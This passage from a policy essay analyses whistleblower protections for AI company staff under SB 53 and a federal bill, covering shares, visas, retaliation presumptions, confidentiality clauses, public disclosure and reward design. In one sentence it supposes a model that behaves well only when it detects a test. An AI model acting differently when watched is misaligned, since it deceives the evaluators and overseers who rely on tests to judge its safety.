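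Protecting evaluators adds people who can report what an employee keeps quiet about. Suppose one employee knows that a company has withheld a test result and has a 60% chance of reporting it, which leaves a 40% chance that it stays hidden. If an evaluator also knows and has an independent 36% chance of reporting it, the chance that it stays hidden drops to 26%. If protection raises the evaluator's chance of reporting to 60%, the chance that it stays hidden drops to 16%.

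The calculation assumes that the company keeps inviting evaluators. A company needs engineers to build a model, but it can release one without outside testing. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it does not require developers to use them. A company that fears reports could give evaluators less access or choose ones who are less likely to report, and an evaluator who was not invited to test the next model would struggle to prove retaliation. Protection for evaluators would therefore work better if the law also required outside testing.

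### Shares, visas and proof of retaliation

Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about \$557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in shares. The federal bill would give whistleblowers who win a retaliation case twice their back pay, but it does not mention shares. A California court held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages.

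If an engineer on that median pay receives half of it in shares and spends a year out of work after reporting, they lose \$557,000. Double back pay on the salary alone is the same amount, so the doubling only makes up for leaving out the shares. It doesn't cover any shares from earlier years that the company has cancelled. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to count shares as back pay, which would raise the award to about \$1.1 million. They accept that courts could probably already compensate people for lost shares, but think the uncertainty deters senior staff in particular.

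Protecting shares can also make immunity effective. Suppose the employee with an expected loss of \$600,000 in shares faces no other retaliation. If a court would restore the shares in three out of four cases, the expected loss falls to \$150,000. In the earlier reporting example, 46% of insiders would then report without immunity and 70% with it, whereas immunity made no difference when the shares had no protection.

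Another reason to protect AI company staff is that a company can punish them by withholding their shares, which costs it nothing and leaves its other shareholders better off. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, investigating companies that nobody has reported protects informants because a firm loses money whenever it retaliates. If retaliation is free, an official has to investigate unreported companies as often as reported ones to stop firms from silencing insiders.

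Fines could change that. Gitau and colleagues propose a penalty for retaliation of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, or \$50 million for a company with revenue of \$5 billion. Suppose an investigation would cost this company \$100 million by delaying a release, and that officials can always prove retaliation. Officials can then investigate reported companies at up to 1.5 times the rate of others, so if they investigate 90% of reported companies, they have to investigate at least 60% of the rest. That would be impractical in an industry with thousands of firms. But in January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two frontier developers under SB 53, OpenAI and xAI. Even if there are more now, an office could examine all of them regularly.

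California's fine for retaliation is at most \$10,000, compared with up to \$1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules. A court order is probably the stronger deterrent. Under SB 53, a judge can stop a dismissal during the case if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Keeping the job also lets an employee's shares continue to vest. Keeping the job can matter even more to employees who need an employer to sponsor their visas, who might have to leave the country if they lost it. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to treat the withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation and to give affected workers temporary permission to stay.

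Retaliation remains hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns. It accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

Under both SB 53 and the federal bill, an employee has to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Gitau and colleagues propose going further by presuming that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. California's general whistleblower law has included a similar presumption since January 2024.

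The presumption gives employees who expect to lose their jobs a reason to report something, because a report brings 90 days of stronger protection. Gitau and colleagues do not discuss this drawback. In Mechtenberg and colleagues' experiment, protection after any report more than tripled false reports by employees who were likely to be dismissed. The effect should be smaller here, because an employee still needs a reasonable belief and the employer can rebut the presumption, but it is likely to be strongest when a company is cutting staff.

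### Secrets and confidentiality clauses

AI companies have resisted whistleblower bills less than most other AI regulation. In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold knew of no substantial industry opposition to the federal bill, and some prominent critics of AI regulation had reacted favourably to SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI supports such laws but describes two objections that employers could reasonably make. If a law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a competitor could obtain the model's secrets by hiring someone who knew them. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

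Both objections apply mainly to disclosure outside government. The federal bill protects reports to officials and within the company, so it does not protect an engineer who takes code to a competitor. It also protects people who report security weaknesses that could let someone steal an advanced model, which should help companies keep their secrets.

The bill may do too little for an insider who needs to hand over secret material, because it protects only a "lawful act". Suppose an engineer gives confidential test results to an official, and the results show a danger that breaks no law. The 2016 immunity requires a suspected violation, so the disclosure might be unlawful, and the employer could argue that the bill does not apply. A court might reject this argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but the engineer could not count on that. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing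 Law*, recommend immunity from civil and criminal liability for every protected disclosure, which would solve the problem. The same two nonprofits published Gitau and colleagues' list of amendments in the same month, but that list does not include this immunity.

California's general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5, has a similar gap because it does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. An engineer who gives secret code to an official as evidence of a crime may therefore have federal immunity from a trade secret suit but no state protection from dismissal. SB 53's protections contain no such exception, so the few employees they cover are safer.

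Lawmakers can either make confidentiality agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers or forbid employers to use them to discourage reports. The federal bill takes the first approach. Its protections override any contract, but a company could still ask staff to sign one that seemed to prohibit reporting. In the earlier example, full immunity raised the true-report rate from 36% to 60%, but only to 48% if insiders half trusted it. A threatening clause could similarly reduce trust in the immunity among employees who had never consulted a lawyer, even if no court would enforce the clause.

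Gitau and colleagues therefore want to ban such clauses, as the Securities and Exchange Commission already does for reports made to it. SB 53 bans them for covered employees and requires companies to tell these employees about their rights. Luskin (2025) welcomes the requirement to post these rights in the workplace but criticises other aspects of the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

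### Whether to protect public warnings

None of the American laws in the table protects an insider who goes to the press. The two nonprofits have given conflicting advice on whether that should change. Ganz and Koch advise against protecting such disclosures because doing so would be unprecedented in the United States. Gitau and colleagues, who include both Ganz and Koch, would protect public disclosure if an earlier report had brought no adequate action within a reasonable time, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if reporting through other channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. They would not protect disclosure of classified information.

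The rule about earlier reports combines sealed disclosure with publication, which can have a larger net benefit than either alone. For a secret like the drug data in the earlier table, sealed disclosure alone had a net benefit of \$68.5 million, and immediate publication had one of \$88 million. If insiders go to officials first and publish only if the officials don't act, the net benefit is about \$105 million, because some publications become unnecessary.

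For AI, publication may also help people misuse a model. In this example, the combined rule is better than sealed disclosure only if each publication causes less than about \$55 million of additional harm on average. An account of how a company misled its board should cause far less harm than that, but instructions for making a model design a weapon could cause far more. A law could therefore protect public statements that a danger exists while keeping the technical details confidential. The futility condition is harder to justify, because an insider would have to judge in advance how officials would respond.

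### Rewards when there is no fine

If a danger breaks no law, there is no penalty to fund a reward. SB 53 allows fines of up to \$1 million per violation for large developers but gives whistleblowers no share. At the Securities and Exchange Commission's rates of 10% to 30%, the largest fine would yield a reward of \$100,000 to \$300,000, less than many AI engineers earn in a year. The Commission's own programme would pay nothing for a fine of that size, because it pays rewards only when sanctions exceed \$1 million.

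Buccirossi and colleagues' rule can be used to estimate the reward needed. If reporting costs the employee \$600,000 in shares and the penalty for fabrication is \$300,000, the reward should be \$1.5 million, which is more than the whole fine. A government could pay rewards from public money, but officials would have to put a price on a disaster that had not happened, without a court judgment confirming that it would have happened.

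Gitau and colleagues suggest that letting shares vest early could work like a reward, but they propose it as a remedy for retaliation, so it would pay only those whose employers had punished them. Beri and Baker found moral motives far more often than financial ones, so protecting the shares an employee already has seems a better use of effort than offering a reward.

### Whether the receiving office can act

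SB 53 lets covered employees use the California Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. *Labor Code section 1102.7* requires the office to pass calls to the appropriate authority and to keep them confidential during the initial review. A safety researcher might report, for example, that a model behaves well only when it detects a test. If the danger breaks no law, there may be no appropriate authority. The Institute for Law & AI found that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act without a violation, that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

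This weakness also discourages insiders from reporting. In the reporting example, if insiders care only about fixing the danger and see a 30% chance that the office will understand and act, even the most committed insider values a report at only \$150,000. Retaliation costs \$200,000, so nobody reports even with full immunity. If the chance rises to 70%, about 43% of insiders report. Hiring a few technical experts could therefore bring in more reports than adding another legal protection.

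Ganz and Koch recommend that any agency receiving these reports have technical expertise or ready access to it. They also want deadlines like those in the EU Directive, which gives authorities seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to provide feedback. Gitau and colleagues describe the EU AI Office's channel as the world's first to specialise in AI. The federal bill would not create such an office. The Institute for Law & AI has suggested one with experience of handling sensitive information about AI, and in 2025 named the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security as a natural choice.

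SB 53 allows the Attorney General to pass whistleblowers' reports to other state agencies, including the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' summaries of internal risks. Officials there could compare the reports with the summaries. If they routinely questioned every large developer about its summary, a question prompted by a whistleblower's report would not stand out.

There is little evidence yet of how these laws work in practice. In 2024 lawyers for OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's nondisclosure agreements broke the Commission's rules, but the complaint relied on securities law. SB 53's protections took effect in January 2026, and the Attorney General must publish yearly anonymised totals of the reports it has reviewed, starting on 1 January 2027.

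Those totals will leave out warnings that employees gave only to their own companies or to federal authorities. A low number could mean that companies are behaving well, few employees qualify, or employees are afraid to speak. To tell these explanations apart, the state would need other information, such as how many warnings employees raise through companies' internal channels and how often routine inspections find dangers that nobody reported.
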